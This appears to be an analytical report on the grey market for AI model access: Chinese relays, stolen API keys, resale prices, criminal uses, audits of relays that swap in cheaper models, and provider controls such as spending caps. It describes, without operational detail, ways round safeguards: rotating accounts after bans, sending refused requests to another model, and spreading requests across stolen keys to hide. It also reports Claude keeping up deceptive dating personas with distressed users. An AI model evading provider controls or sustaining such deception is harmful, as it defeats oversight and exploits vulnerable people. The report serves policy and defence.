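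Bans interrupt supply but haven't stopped it. Anthropic banned one operator's accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down its relays. The operator was back within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to another pool. Ahn describes specialists who replace a banned account within 24 hours.

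Some sellers don't recover from bans. A source told Tech Planet that when OpenAI bans many accounts at once, a batch of small relays disappears, often with their customers' money. Buyers therefore bear some of the loss from a ban, as they do when Jet Night runs out of keys. Anthropic now tries to trace relay accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. This could make banned accounts harder to replace, but Anthropic hasn't published results showing that it does.

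The limits have clearly created work for middlemen, who sell the phone numbers, cards and faces needed to meet each new requirement. Qian warns that the people whose faces are used may later find accounts or loans in their names. The ownership rule probably also created some new customers for relays, because it cut off foreign subsidiaries that had been able to buy directly. Nobody has measured how many turned to a relay.

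Qian argues that blocking access rarely stops determined users and makes it profitable to sell ways around the block. The relays' low prices complicate this argument. If the ban were the main reason for the market, buyers would probably pay more than list price, as people often do for smuggled goods. They pay much less because relays also exploit cheap subscriptions and free credits. Poison Claude and Jet Night exploited similar gaps without depending on a national ban.

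Ending the ban would therefore shrink this market but not eliminate it. A Chinese company that needs reliable service, privacy and a proper invoice might well pay Anthropic directly, but a student who can get a month's light use for a few yuan might still use a relay. Anthropic's stated reason for the ban is national security, so it may accept a larger grey market as a consequence of refusing service to companies it considers dangerous.

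### Would enforcement help?

Feldman, Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao argue in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the resellers are breaking the law and that "Washington has the tools to go after them". The sellers advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, so investigators wouldn't have much trouble finding them. But, as in the Storm-2139 case, many live where American courts have little power.

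Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, expects government action to have little effect because the trade is profitable and its participants adapt. He was unimpressed by the White House's promises in April to share information and "explore" ways to hold foreign companies accountable. He thinks penalties against particular companies are more promising, for instance against Alibaba, which has shares listed in New York and does business in the United States. But trade relations make such penalties harder to impose. In June, Washington reportedly held off on a plan to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist, to avoid a dispute with Beijing.

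The US government has also tried controlling the models themselves. Export law lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a letter, as Lawfare explained in June 2026. The department used such a letter for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. Uren thinks the controls probably would have stopped Chinese distillation of those models, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using them. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questioned whether access to a model on a company's own servers counts as an export.

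In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) objects to treating distillation as theft, arguing that Washington can't call it fair use when American companies train on the world's writing and then call it a malicious attack when Chinese companies train on American models' answers. The objection has force against a law aimed at distillation itself, but much less against prosecuting relay operators for using stolen cards and keys, which is illegal whatever the buyer does with the answers.

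So far the Chinese authorities seem to have put more direct pressure on the trade than Washington has. In addition to the arrest in Shanghai, the Ministry of State Security warned the public about relays in June. The version carried by the state news agency Xinhua (新华网, *AI中转站”，风险要防范*, 2026) lists stolen data, substituted models and the transfer of sensitive information abroad among the risks. In September, after Anthropic's report, China's internet regulator questioned all seven companies named in it and then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Ahn's summary of reporting by The Information. The regulator had not decided on any penalties by early October.

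According to Ahn, officials tolerated distillation while it brought American capabilities into China, but became concerned when they learned that it was also sending Chinese data out. The conversations Anthropic described included camera footage of a person under surveillance and work on a police database. If Ahn is right, Beijing may act against careless handling of data while leaving distillation alone, and relays that keep sensitive Chinese data out of American hands could survive.

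Payment is another possible target, as it was with the spammers who relied on a few banks. Relays in China need cards that American providers will accept, and Ahn reports that some operators load theirs with a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. None of these studies establishes how many companies issue the cards. If only a few do, pressuring them could disrupt many relays, including those run by operators beyond the reach of American courts.

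## What criminals do with the access they buy

Most customers of China's relays seem to want a model for ordinary work. Other people want one for fraud, break-ins or research that the provider forbids, and the same relays and stolen keys can serve them too. Whether this adds to the harm in the world depends on what they would otherwise have done:

extra harm = harm done with stolen or resold access − harm the same person would have done without it

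Someone who loses a stolen key might open an ordinary account, run a free model, buy ready-made malware or give up. Investigators can sometimes see what a person did with stolen access, but they have to infer what that person would have done without it.

### The criminal chatbots of 2023

Criminals were selling AI services to each other before the term LLMjacking came into use. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings dated November 2022 to October 2023 on nine underground markets and forums. They found 25 listings for 14 chatbots, including WormGPT, FraudGPT and BadGPT. The sellers promised malicious code, phishing emails or fake websites. They call these services Mallas, short for malicious LLM applications.

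Several of the services were wrappers around ordinary models. The researchers obtained nine of the 14 and found that BadGPT and XXXGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while Evil-GPT and WolfGPT used older OpenAI models. XXXGPT cost $90 a month, although anyone could use GPT-3.5 for free through ChatGPT at the time. Its customers were presumably paying for prompts that bypassed GPT-3.5's restrictions, or to avoid using their own accounts.

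Lin and colleagues report that these services cost $5–199, compared with $399 for malicious code from a conventional vendor. The chatbots are less of a bargain than these prices suggest, because many charged by the month and their code may not work, whereas a malware vendor sells a finished product. In the researchers' tests, DarkGPT and EscapeGPT did write malicious code that compiled and that antivirus scanners missed, but most of the services were poor at making phishing sites.

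Some customers paid and got nothing. The researchers bought WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, and forum members made similar complaints. WormGPT still took in more than $28,000 in two months, equivalent to roughly 240 monthly payments at its price of €109. These sales show that people wanted a criminal chatbot, but they are much weaker evidence of harm, because a customer who never received access can't have misused it.

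### Attacks run on other people's keys

*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes MONST3R-AI, an automated hacking tool sold without a model. The security company Bitsight found it for sale on a restricted criminal forum. The buyer supplies stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a budget limit and gives the tool a list of targets. The buyer doesn't pay for the model usage, but the limit might keep the bill small enough for the key's owner not to notice.

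The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, or about five per machine. Bitsight could not verify this, and security scanners also report minor faults, so the number of findings is not a count of break-ins. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate, and expects criminals to start selling keys purely to run such scanners. In June, Sysdig had also reported an attack program that used hijacked access to AI models for its reasoning.

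Anthropic's September report has better evidence of actual damage, because the company could see what attackers asked Claude to do. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen API keys. The hacktivist pursued 42 targets, mainly European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14. The stolen data included about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which gave people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a site where anyone could look up supporters of the targeted movement by name.

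Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used one victim's key for about three weeks. According to Anthropic, they used it to help break into a French retail chain, and one of them kept working on a shop for stolen payment cards. In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking platforms stole keys from an AI vendor, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days.

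In all three cases the attackers stole the keys themselves. The cases show what criminals can do with stolen access, but they are not evidence about the customers of shops like Jet Night.

### Criminals who went through resellers

The clearest criminal customer in the report is a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. About three-quarters of the profiles users saw were AI personas presented as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy in-app coins to keep talking. Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages from Claude and found that the studio relied on Chinese resellers to supply and rotate its accounts.

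Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or distress. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. The studio therefore had little need for a relay to help it avoid refusals.

Two other cases involve biologists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. One relay platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a grant application from the platform for research that could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The platform's developers bought their access to Claude from grey-market resellers and routed requests that Claude refused to a competitor's model.

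The other relay had more than a dozen unrelated customers. One used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox, in about an hour. The filter allowed this request because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Both projects could be used for medicine or weapons, so it is hard to say how much harm the access did, if any.

Criminal customers can also be victims. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. As with WormGPT, counting the people who paid for access would overstate how many received it.

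### Four reasons to avoid an account of one's own

A criminal might want stolen or resold access because it costs less, hides who is asking, continues after an account is banned or leads to fewer refusals. Different measures address different motives, so halving the list price would not deter someone who buys such access mainly for fear of a ban.

The strongest evidence is that criminals use the access they buy to survive bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two groups that Google links to China. One tried to use software that opens premium accounts automatically, which Google's researchers interpret as protection against losing any single account. The other, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used relay programs to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. The dating studio also rotated its accounts. Check Point Research's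 *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) adds that stolen keys give attackers access that requires no registration and is somewhat harder for providers to revoke.

There is also direct evidence of hiding. The hacktivist's software spread requests across several stolen keys, so that they mixed with the owners' own traffic. Users of the Storm-2139 tools had similar protection. But the cover is imperfect, since Anthropic still reconstructed the hacktivist's campaign in detail, and anyone who buys access also has to trust the seller. Pogorelec reports that a breach of WormGPT in 2026 exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription tiers of about 19,000 users. (This may not be the same operation that took the researchers' money in 2023.)

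Cost is harder to isolate as a motive because every stolen key saves money, whatever else the thief wanted. The Russian-speaking criminal switched to the victim's keys as soon as they were available, perhaps to save money, to hide, or both. Advertisements do appeal to price, and Sophos' *AI in the underground* quotes a seller who described access to several models as cost-effective. The advertisement shows what the seller thought buyers wanted, but the dating studio's volume is better evidence that price could matter to a real customer.

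A stolen key does not by itself reduce refusals, because it reaches the same model with the same safety training. Pogorelec writes that MONST3R-AI's setup sidesteps that training, but the tool would need more than a key to do so. A refusal does matter less to someone using a stolen key, because any warning goes to the key's owner, as in the Storm-2139 case. A relay can also send the request to another model, as the biologists' platform did. That case is evidence of this motive, at least for the people who built the platform.

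The studio and the biologists had another reason too, since Anthropic doesn't sell to people where they live.

### The free alternative

Anyone who mainly wants privacy, freedom from bans and few refusals can download an open-weight model. Many of these models are uncensored, meaning their makers trained them without safeguards or removed the safeguards later. Users can run them on a private or rented machine, where no AI provider reads their requests.

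Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Testing them all was impractical, so the researchers started with models and training data they had already labelled, then classified the rest using records of which models derived from which others. They checked a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored.

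People had downloaded 25 of these models more than a million times each, and one of them, Mistral-7B-v0.1, more than 19 million times. These counts don't measure criminal use, since Mistral-7B is a general-purpose model that many developers build on. It counts as uncensored because it came without safeguards.

The forum evidence is more relevant, but there is much less of it. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where people mainly wanted the models for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, and shared scripts to help them. Criminals who could follow these instructions had little reason to pay $90 a month for a wrapper.

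Why, then, would anyone buy stolen access to Claude? One likely reason is that it does the work better. A buyer's choice puts a minimum on how much better:

extra value of the stronger model ≥ price of stolen access − cost of running an open model

If stolen access costs $60 a month, running an open model would cost $20, and the two differ only in capability, then the stronger model's extra capability is worth at least $40 a month to someone who chooses the stolen access. If the buyer also gets less privacy and more refusals, the extra capability must be worth more than $40. If the buyer doesn't know how to run an open model, some of the $40 pays for convenience.

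At many resellers' prices, a buyer's choice of a commercial model over an open-weight one reveals little. Pogorelec describes one reseller, CloseRouter, that advertised both kinds at around ten cents per million tokens. If the two cost about the same, picking the commercial model shows a preference but not how strong it is. Running an open-weight model costs money even though its files are free, and CloseRouter undercut the official price of one of these too. It charged $0.053 per million input tokens for GLM, while GLM's maker charged $1.12, a resale ratio of about 0.05.

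The effort people make to get access to a model can show how much they value it better than the price they pay. The Russian-speaking criminal evidently wanted a better model enough to try more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, none of which worked. Other people give up quality to avoid refusals. In another of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher planning work on bird flu spent weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, among the company's weakest models, because the filters on its stronger ones blocked the subject.

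Researchers disagree about who prefers open models. Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 forums from February to August 2026, and thinks skilled criminals are moving to models such as GLM and DeepSeek, partly because no provider can ban their users. Check Point Research instead associates the debate over commercial, jailbroken and local models with less skilled users. Both may be right, since newcomers may want to avoid paying and experts may want to avoid being watched. As open models improve, stolen access to frontier models adds less to the harm criminals can do.

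### Most forum members are not master hackers

Stolen access adds little harm if its users can't do much with a model. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) searched for discussions of AI in CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of posts from underground forums. It examined whether AI was helping people learn cybercrime or changing its economics, and found that forum members were not widely using AI to overcome a lack of skill. Low-skilled members had little use for it because they could already get ready-made scripts.

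This fits the older markets, where beginners could buy infected computers or rent a booter without writing any code. Sophos also found forum members asking one another for basic help with setting up and using AI tools. Rapid7 (2026) sees a larger role for AI, arguing that it makes the work easier and lets a wider range of people do certain tasks, but does not replace the criminals.

Anthropic concludes nearly the opposite from its own cases, that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The two sources cover different people. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical, while CrimeBB contains what ordinary members post, and those who succeed may not post about it. The Cambridge study also appeared in March 2026, before many of the attacks Anthropic describes.

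Skilled criminals do seem to benefit. Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals planning a mass attack using a software flaw unknown to the program's developers, and has high confidence that an AI model helped them find and exploit it. Google may have stopped the attack before it happened. Google doesn't think the criminals used Gemini, and it is unknown how they got access to whichever model they used.

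Counts of forum posts can't establish what criminals do with the access they buy. In Bitsight's data, discussion of AI rose by 45% while mentions of ransomware fell by 49%. These figures don't show that criminals replaced ransomware with AI, because Bitsight attributes part of the fall to police takedowns and to people moving their conversations to private channels.

### Would they have done it anyway?

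Many people misuse models without stealing or buying access. Leaving aside distillation, Anthropic's September report describes about three dozen operations that used Claude, and mentions stolen or resold access in only six. In many of the others, people opened accounts themselves and disguised their location where necessary. The true share involving stolen or resold access could be higher, because Anthropic doesn't always explain how people got access, and activity on a stolen key is easier to mistake for the owner's.

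In some of the six cases, stolen access probably made little difference to whether the attack happened. The Russian-speaking criminal was already using other keys before taking the victim's. The hacktivist might have managed with ordinary accounts, but each ban would have delayed the work somewhat, and a month without a ban may have allowed more break-ins. The relay gave the biologists a model that Anthropic had refused to sell them, though they could also use one from Anthropic's competitor.

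The dating studio is the case where a low price is most likely to have increased the harm. If each of its 2.36 million messages cost as much as a role-play request to Permiso's decoy, just under five cents, the total at list price would be about $110,000, or $4.40 for each of the 25,000 people it reached. At the typical Chinese relay's ratio of 0.14, that falls to about 62 cents per person. If the average user spent $2 on coins, the studio would lose money at list price but make money through the relay, before other expenses.

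These figures are only illustrative, since Anthropic doesn't give the studio's costs or income, and a smaller model could have cost a tenth as much. But they show why price matters more for some crimes than others. A fraud that earns a little from each of thousands of people may depend on cheap inference, while a gang demanding $1.5 million from one company could easily afford the official price.

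## What prices reveal about supply, risk and demand

Cheap access matters most to people who use a lot of it and earn little from each request, as the dating studio did. But it is hard to say how cheap the access is, because some resellers discount the official price per token while others discount a subscription or charge a flat fee, and few published prices come from people who paid them.

### The prices side by side

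Most of the prices below come from cases already described. ChinaTalk's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* adds some from 2025, and the Poison Claude price is the seller's own claim, quoted in Okta's *Free tokens for sale*.

| Date | Product | Resale ratio | Source of the access | Type of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | XXXGPT, $90 a month | None (ChatGPT offered the same model free) | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Advertised |
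| About 2025 | Relay studied by Sysdig, $30 for 30 days | Depends on use | Stolen keys | Advertised |
| 2025 | Azure access linked to Storm-2139, over $100 | Unknown | Allegedly stolen keys | Informant's claim |
| 2025 | Official Claude Pro account in China, with a VPN | 1.35 | Anthropic subscription | Advertised |
| 2025 | Claude Pro through a mirror site in China | 0.45 | Unknown | Advertised |
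| 2025 | Chinese relays | 0.1–0.3 | Mixed | Advertised |
| December 2025 | Three shadow APIs | 0.29–7.25 | Undisclosed | Researchers bought access |
| January 2026 | Silver.inc | 0.4–0.6 | Probably open servers, at least in part | Advertised |
| May 2026 | Chinese relays, one yuan per dollar of usage | 0.14 | Mixed | Advertised |
| June 2026 | Ten cheapest of 49 Chinese relays | 0.02–0.06 | Mixed | Advertised |
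| June 2026 | $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan | 0.018 | Unknown | Advertised |
| July 2026 | Poison Claude | 0.05–0.15 | Promotional credit, by the seller's account | Advertised |
| 2026 | CloseRouter, input to GLM | 0.05 | Unknown | Advertised |
| 2026 | Jet Night, $60 a month | 0.24–0.6 of a similar subscription | Stolen keys, at least in part | Advertised |
| October 2026 | One relay in a test of 20 | 0.5 | Undisclosed | Researchers paid it |

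Infostealer logs and fake Twitter accounts are left out of the price comparison because they have no official price. Every price that researchers definitely paid was charged by a seller nobody has shown to be using stolen access.

The cheapest offer is the 425-yuan package, which Lenhard found on a site that compares relay prices. Its price comes to 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage, which still has to be converted. The cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher converts $5 to about 35 yuan, or 7 yuan to the dollar. At that rate,

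resale ratio = 425 ÷ (7 × 3,333) = 0.018

and a dollar buys about $55 of usage. The exact exchange rate hardly matters, since anything from 6.5 to 7.5 yuan gives a ratio between 0.017 and 0.020.

The price being discounted matters much more. Okta reports that grey-market sellers take 70–90% off subscription prices, but a subscription already supplies tokens far below the per-token price. Suppose again that a $200 plan allows $4,000 of usage a month at per-token prices. A reseller who sells the plan for $60 is charging 30% of the subscription price, but only 1.5% of the per-token price if the buyer uses the full allowance.

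Relays can also charge more for usage without changing the price of a package. According to Lenhard, almost all of them run software that lets the operator set a multiplier for how quickly usage drains a customer's balance, so doubling the multiplier doubles the price of the same usage.

### What a low price can mean

When sellers compete hard, prices fall towards their costs, so a low price is evidence of cheap supply. When competition is weak, prices depend more on what buyers are willing to pay. This may be why silver.inc asked about three to four times as much as a typical Chinese relay, even though it would have paid nothing for access taken from open servers. Chinese relays have many rivals, some of which The Information found in the same office building, and buyers can use price-comparison sites. A thief can therefore charge more than someone who splits a subscription, so price alone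 is a poor guide to whether access is stolen.

Buyers may also want a discount because the service could disappear with their money. If they get only part of what they paid for,

effective ratio = advertised ratio ÷ share of the purchase delivered

A buyer paying a ratio of 0.1 would have to lose 90% of the usage before the discount disappeared, and closures don't seem nearly common enough for that. Four of the 17 shadow APIs closed within about seven months, or roughly 4% a month, so someone who tops up monthly should expect to lose only a few percent this way. Small relays probably fail more often than these popular services, but the risk of closure would still explain a small discount much better than one of 90%.

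The seller's risk could matter more, because a thief who expects a stolen key to stop working within hours should accept almost any price for it.

Qian argues that sellers charging 5–10% of the official rate must also earn income from selling customers' prompts and the answers. That seems too strong, because on the assumptions above, a seller splitting a subscription could break even at 5% without that income.

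Several observations would help to tell these explanations apart:

| Reason for the low price | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Stolen keys | Outages or price rises after providers revoke many keys |
| Split subscriptions | Prices that change when a provider alters a plan's usage limits |
| Promotional credit | Price rises after a provider cuts the credit |
| Short-lived credentials | Sales by the day, no refunds, and relays that close within weeks |
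| Strong competition | Many relays cutting prices within days of one another |
| Income from customers' data | A higher price for a service that verifiably keeps no records |
| A fake product | Steady prices after a crackdown, but worse answers |

Jet Night's outages fit the first row. For Chinese relays, the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is two price ranges published about a year apart. In 2025, ChinaTalk reported that relays usually charged 70–90% less than the official price, and Qian gave the same range in May 2026. Between the two reports, Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies abroad and began checking some users' identities.

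The measures may still have had an effect. Prices could have doubled, from 0.1 to 0.2, and stayed within both ranges, and relays may have given customers less for the same price.

### Buyers who pay extra

In 2025 some sellers in China offered official Claude Pro accounts for 199 yuan a month, or about $27, when Anthropic charged $20. The price included a VPN, which accounts for some of the extra $7. A Claude Pro account on a mirror site, an unofficial website that gives access to Claude, cost 65 yuan, about a third as much.

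The gap suggests that some people will pay a lot for an account on Anthropic's own site, although these are asking prices and nobody reported how many accounts sold at each. It also limits the argument, based on low relay prices, that the ban isn't the main reason for the market. The ban may well create demand for accounts above the list price, while the relays serve people who mostly want a bargain.

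The highest prices in this market seem to be for things the provider won't sell, such as an account in China or, in XXXGPT's case, help getting past a model's restrictions.

### Seventeen services in 187 papers

Whether a low price is a bargain depends on what the buyer receives. Zhang and colleagues investigated this after noticing that researchers were using shadow APIs in published work. They searched the code behind 2,113 papers from two AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 of which used a shadow API. They then looked for the same web addresses in other code on GitHub, which brought the total to 17 shadow API services and 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors were at institutions in places such as China, where the official services are restricted.

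The researchers tested eight models at each of three popular services, or 24 endpoints (one model at one service). In their main identity test, they sent each endpoint a set of questions and found which of about 60 known models gave the most similar answers. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from the official ones.

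Four of the 11 cases don't look like cheating, because they matched a larger or newer model than the buyer had ordered. For example, one service's GPT-5-mini looked like GPT-5, which costs five times as much. A seller has little to gain from that, so the test may have confused related models, or the operator may have sent everything to one model for convenience.

The other seven matched something smaller, older or less capable. The GPT-5 offered by two services most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But both scored within eight percentage points of the real GPT-5 on a competition-level mathematics test, which is unlikely for a model that small. The matching method can only pick from the models it was built to recognize, so those services may have been using a different model. The method was right 96% of the time on six endpoints whose models were known, but six endpoints can't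 cover every possible confusion between models.

A service can also sell the right model and still give bad answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each of the three services, although all three had passed the identity test for that model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have reduced or turned off the model's reasoning to save money. (Qian cites this result as evidence of model swapping in an audit of 17 services, but the researchers tested only three of the 17, and for this model the test found no swap.)

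Price had no statistically significant relationship with how much accuracy a buyer lost (p = 0.49). The test covered only 24 endpoints from three sellers, so it could easily have missed a real relationship. The study's claim that the result "directly refutes" the idea that expensive services are more faithful therefore goes too far.

### Twenty relays, tested twice

Wu and colleagues covered more sellers, buying access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both from 20 relays in October 2026. Ten of the relays charged less than 95% of the official price. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version usually got right and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times and flagged relays whose accuracy differed clearly from the official service's.

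The gaps in accuracy varied widely. At one of the seven flagged cheap relays, Claude Opus 5 got 41% of the answers right, compared with 100% through Anthropic. Another relay was flagged for a gap of less than six percentage points.

Seven of ten cheap relays against two of ten others looks like a strong pattern, but if price made no difference, a gap this large would still turn up about 7% of the time. The way the researchers built the sample weakens the pattern further. They started with 11 relays, including a pilot group of four cheap ones, and added nine more after seeing the pilot results. Splitting the first-round results at that point gives:

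| Relays | Cheap ones flagged | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First 11 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Nine added later | 1 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

The pattern disappears among the later relays, which are the better test because the earlier ones had suggested the pattern. But the groups are tiny, and when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, they flagged two of the three cheap later relays they could still measure and one of the five others. A link between price and quality remains plausible but unproven.

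The repeat also showed that a relay can change quickly. Six of the nine relays flagged in the first round were flagged again, and two others were flagged for the first time. One of those two charged the official price and had matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy in the first round, but was 25 percentage points less accurate in the second.

Passing the test is weak evidence of honesty. In simulations where a substitute supplied a quarter of the answers, the researchers always detected Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of either model, but they detected GPT-6 Luna in place of GPT-6 Astra only 4% of the time. Failing the test also doesn't prove substitution.

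Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. Either added instructions or false accounting could explain the difference. The researchers could compare reported tokens with charges at only one of the five, and that relay had billed for the extra tokens.

The researchers also checked for tampering. None of the 3,332 answers to coding and setup requests contained anything malicious, but in the first round four relays returned instructions to run a tool after the researchers had forbidden tool use.

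Neither audit is much help with the cheapest access. The lowest ratio among the 24 endpoints was 0.29. Wu and colleagues also left out relays that had no English interface or took only cryptocurrency. Those criteria would exclude most relays aimed at Chinese customers, and probably Poison Claude.

### Adjusting the price for what arrives

A fairer measure compares what the buyer paid with the official price of what arrived:

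adjusted ratio = amount paid ÷ official price of what the buyer received

Adjusting for the model that buyers apparently received can raise or lower the ratio of a service's price to the official price. One of the three shadow APIs charged more than seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the highest ratio in the price table. Its answers looked like those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs more. If buyers got that model, they paid 2.4 times its official price for input and 1.2 times for output. Another service sold the same apparent upgrade at a discount, and the adjustment lowers its ratio from about 0.7 to between 0.12 and 0.23.

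Extra tokens raise the cost of short requests by the largest proportion. The relay known to have billed for its extra tokens reported 4,418 input tokens for a question that the official service counted as 36. It charged a tenth of its normal rate for most of them because they were cached, but the input still cost 17 times what 36 tokens would have cost there. The same number of extra tokens would add only 3% to the input cost of a 17,000-token prompt, which is about the average length on the relay that Sysdig studied.

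Qian points out that coding work benefits a great deal from prompt caching, but relays that rotate accounts often lose the savings. If the official service charges a tenth of its normal price for cached text, a relay that charges 0.3 of the normal price is three times as expensive for that text.

When access sells for 2% of list price, these corrections rarely remove the whole discount. If half the answers were worthless, the buyer would still pay only 4% of list price for the useful ones. But a wrong answer to a medical question can do harm that far outweighs the few cents the buyer paid for it.

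### The victim's loss for each dollar earned

If a thief sells all the stolen usage and the victim pays list price for it,

victim's loss per dollar earned = 1 ÷ resale ratio

| Resale ratio | Victim's loss per dollar earned | Thief's income per dollar of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $20.00 | 5 cents |
| 0.10 | $10.00 | 10 cents |
| 0.14 | $7.14 | 14 cents |
| 0.40 | $2.50 | 40 cents |
| 0.60 | $1.67 | 60 cents |
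| Cryptojacking (Sysdig's estimate) | $53 | 2 cents |

At these ratios, a thief who resells model access earns about 3 to 32 times as much per dollar of victim loss as a cryptojacker. Only the cheapest offers bring the seller close to a cryptojacker's earnings per dollar lost. If the 425-yuan package had come from stolen keys, the victims would have lost about $55 for each dollar the seller earned.

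A less wasteful crime can be just as harmful, because it makes smaller thefts worthwhile. Suppose a break-in takes $100 worth of effort. To recover that, a cryptojacker would have to run up a bill of about $5,300, while someone who resells model access and earns 10 cents per dollar billed to the victim would need to run up only $1,000. If the victim caught the theft at $2,000, the cryptojacker would lose money but the reseller would still profit.

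Real losses per dollar will differ from the table, partly because thieves don't sell everything they take and buyers don't use everything they pay for. These pull in opposite directions:

loss per dollar earned = share of purchases that buyers use ÷ (resale ratio × share of stolen usage that goes to buyers)

Suppose the ratio is 0.1, buyers use 60% of the credit they buy, and the thief accounts for the other 20% of stolen usage. The victim would then lose $7.50 for each dollar the thief earns, compared with $10 if buyers used all their credit and the thief used none. Credit that buyers leave unused lowers the victim's loss per dollar earned.

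For flat plans, the account owners' loss for each dollar the seller takes in depends on how many people subscribe and how much they use. The relay that Sysdig studied handled about $146,000 of usage a month at list price and charged $30 for 30 days. Sysdig didn't report how many people were paying. With about 490 paying subscribers, the relay would have earned ten cents for each dollar of usage. With 49, it would have earned one cent, and the account owners would have lost $100 for each dollar it took in.

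List price can also overstate the loss, because it is normally higher than the cost of running the model. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider spends 40 cents to supply usage listed at a dollar. At a ratio of 0.1, each dollar the thief earns corresponds to $10 of usage at list price, which the provider spends $4 to supply. If the provider forgives the victim's bill, it loses that $4. If the victim pays, the victim loses $10 and the provider keeps $6 after costs. A provider that insists on payment can therefore profit from a theft, though it may lose the customer.

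## Which provider controls cost resellers most

A provider can make resale less profitable by limiting how much a credential can spend, cutting it off sooner or making it harder to replace. The earlier formula for a thief's takings needs only a few more terms to compare these controls. Let *V* be a credential's usable value, meaning the list value of the usage a reseller can get out of it:

*V* = min(*C*, *u* × *T*)

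reseller's profit = *r* × *V* − *K* − *P*

A credential stops being useful when it reaches its spending cap or when someone revokes it, whichever comes first.

| Term | Meaning | Controls that change it |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | The most the credential can spend before the provider refuses requests | Hard spending caps, prepayment, smaller free credits |
| *u* | The list value of the usage it supplies per hour | Rate limits, restrictions to cheaper models |
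| *T* | The revocation time in hours | Alerts, automatic revocation, short-lived tokens |
| *r* | The resale ratio | Few directly; it depends on competition and on what buyers will pay |
| *K* | The cost of obtaining and running a working credential | Secret scanning, device-bound sessions, sign-up and identity checks |
| *P* | The expected penalty: the chance of being caught times the loss if caught | Lawsuits, arrests, seizures |

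The formula assumes the reseller sells all of the usage. A relay with few customers might never reach a cap or a rate limit.

### A million dollars in eight hours

The bill of nearly $1 million in Google's best-known case may have built up in eight hours. If so, the thief was using about $125,000 of inference an hour, which is a useful worst case.

Suppose the reseller charges a ratio of 0.1, spends $300 to get the credential and faces an expected penalty of $200. These three numbers are invented.

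| Control | Usable value | Reseller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the owner revokes the key after eight hours | $1,000,000 | $99,500 |
| An alert that the owner reads and acts on after two hours | $250,000 | $24,500 |
| A rate limit that slows the thief to a tenth of the speed, for eight hours | $100,000 | $9,500 |
| A $10,000 cap that takes ten minutes to work | $30,800 | $2,580 |
| The rate limit and the two-hour alert together | $25,000 | $2,000 |
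| A $10,000 cap that works at once | $10,000 | $500 |

At $125,000 an hour, the thief would reach the $10,000 cap in just under five minutes, then spend another $20,800, about twice the cap, during the ten-minute delay. That delay is realistic. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced monthly caps for Google's Gemini customers with a delay of about ten minutes, and customers pay for anything they overspend in that time.

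Even with the instant cap, the reseller makes $500 on each stolen credential. The theft becomes unprofitable only if a credential's usable value falls below (*K* + *P*) ÷ *r*, which is $5,000 here. The cap hurts the reseller mainly by requiring more credentials. Supplying a million dollars of usage now takes 100 stolen credentials instead of one, which raises the reseller's costs, including expected penalties, from $500 to $50,000, or half of revenue.

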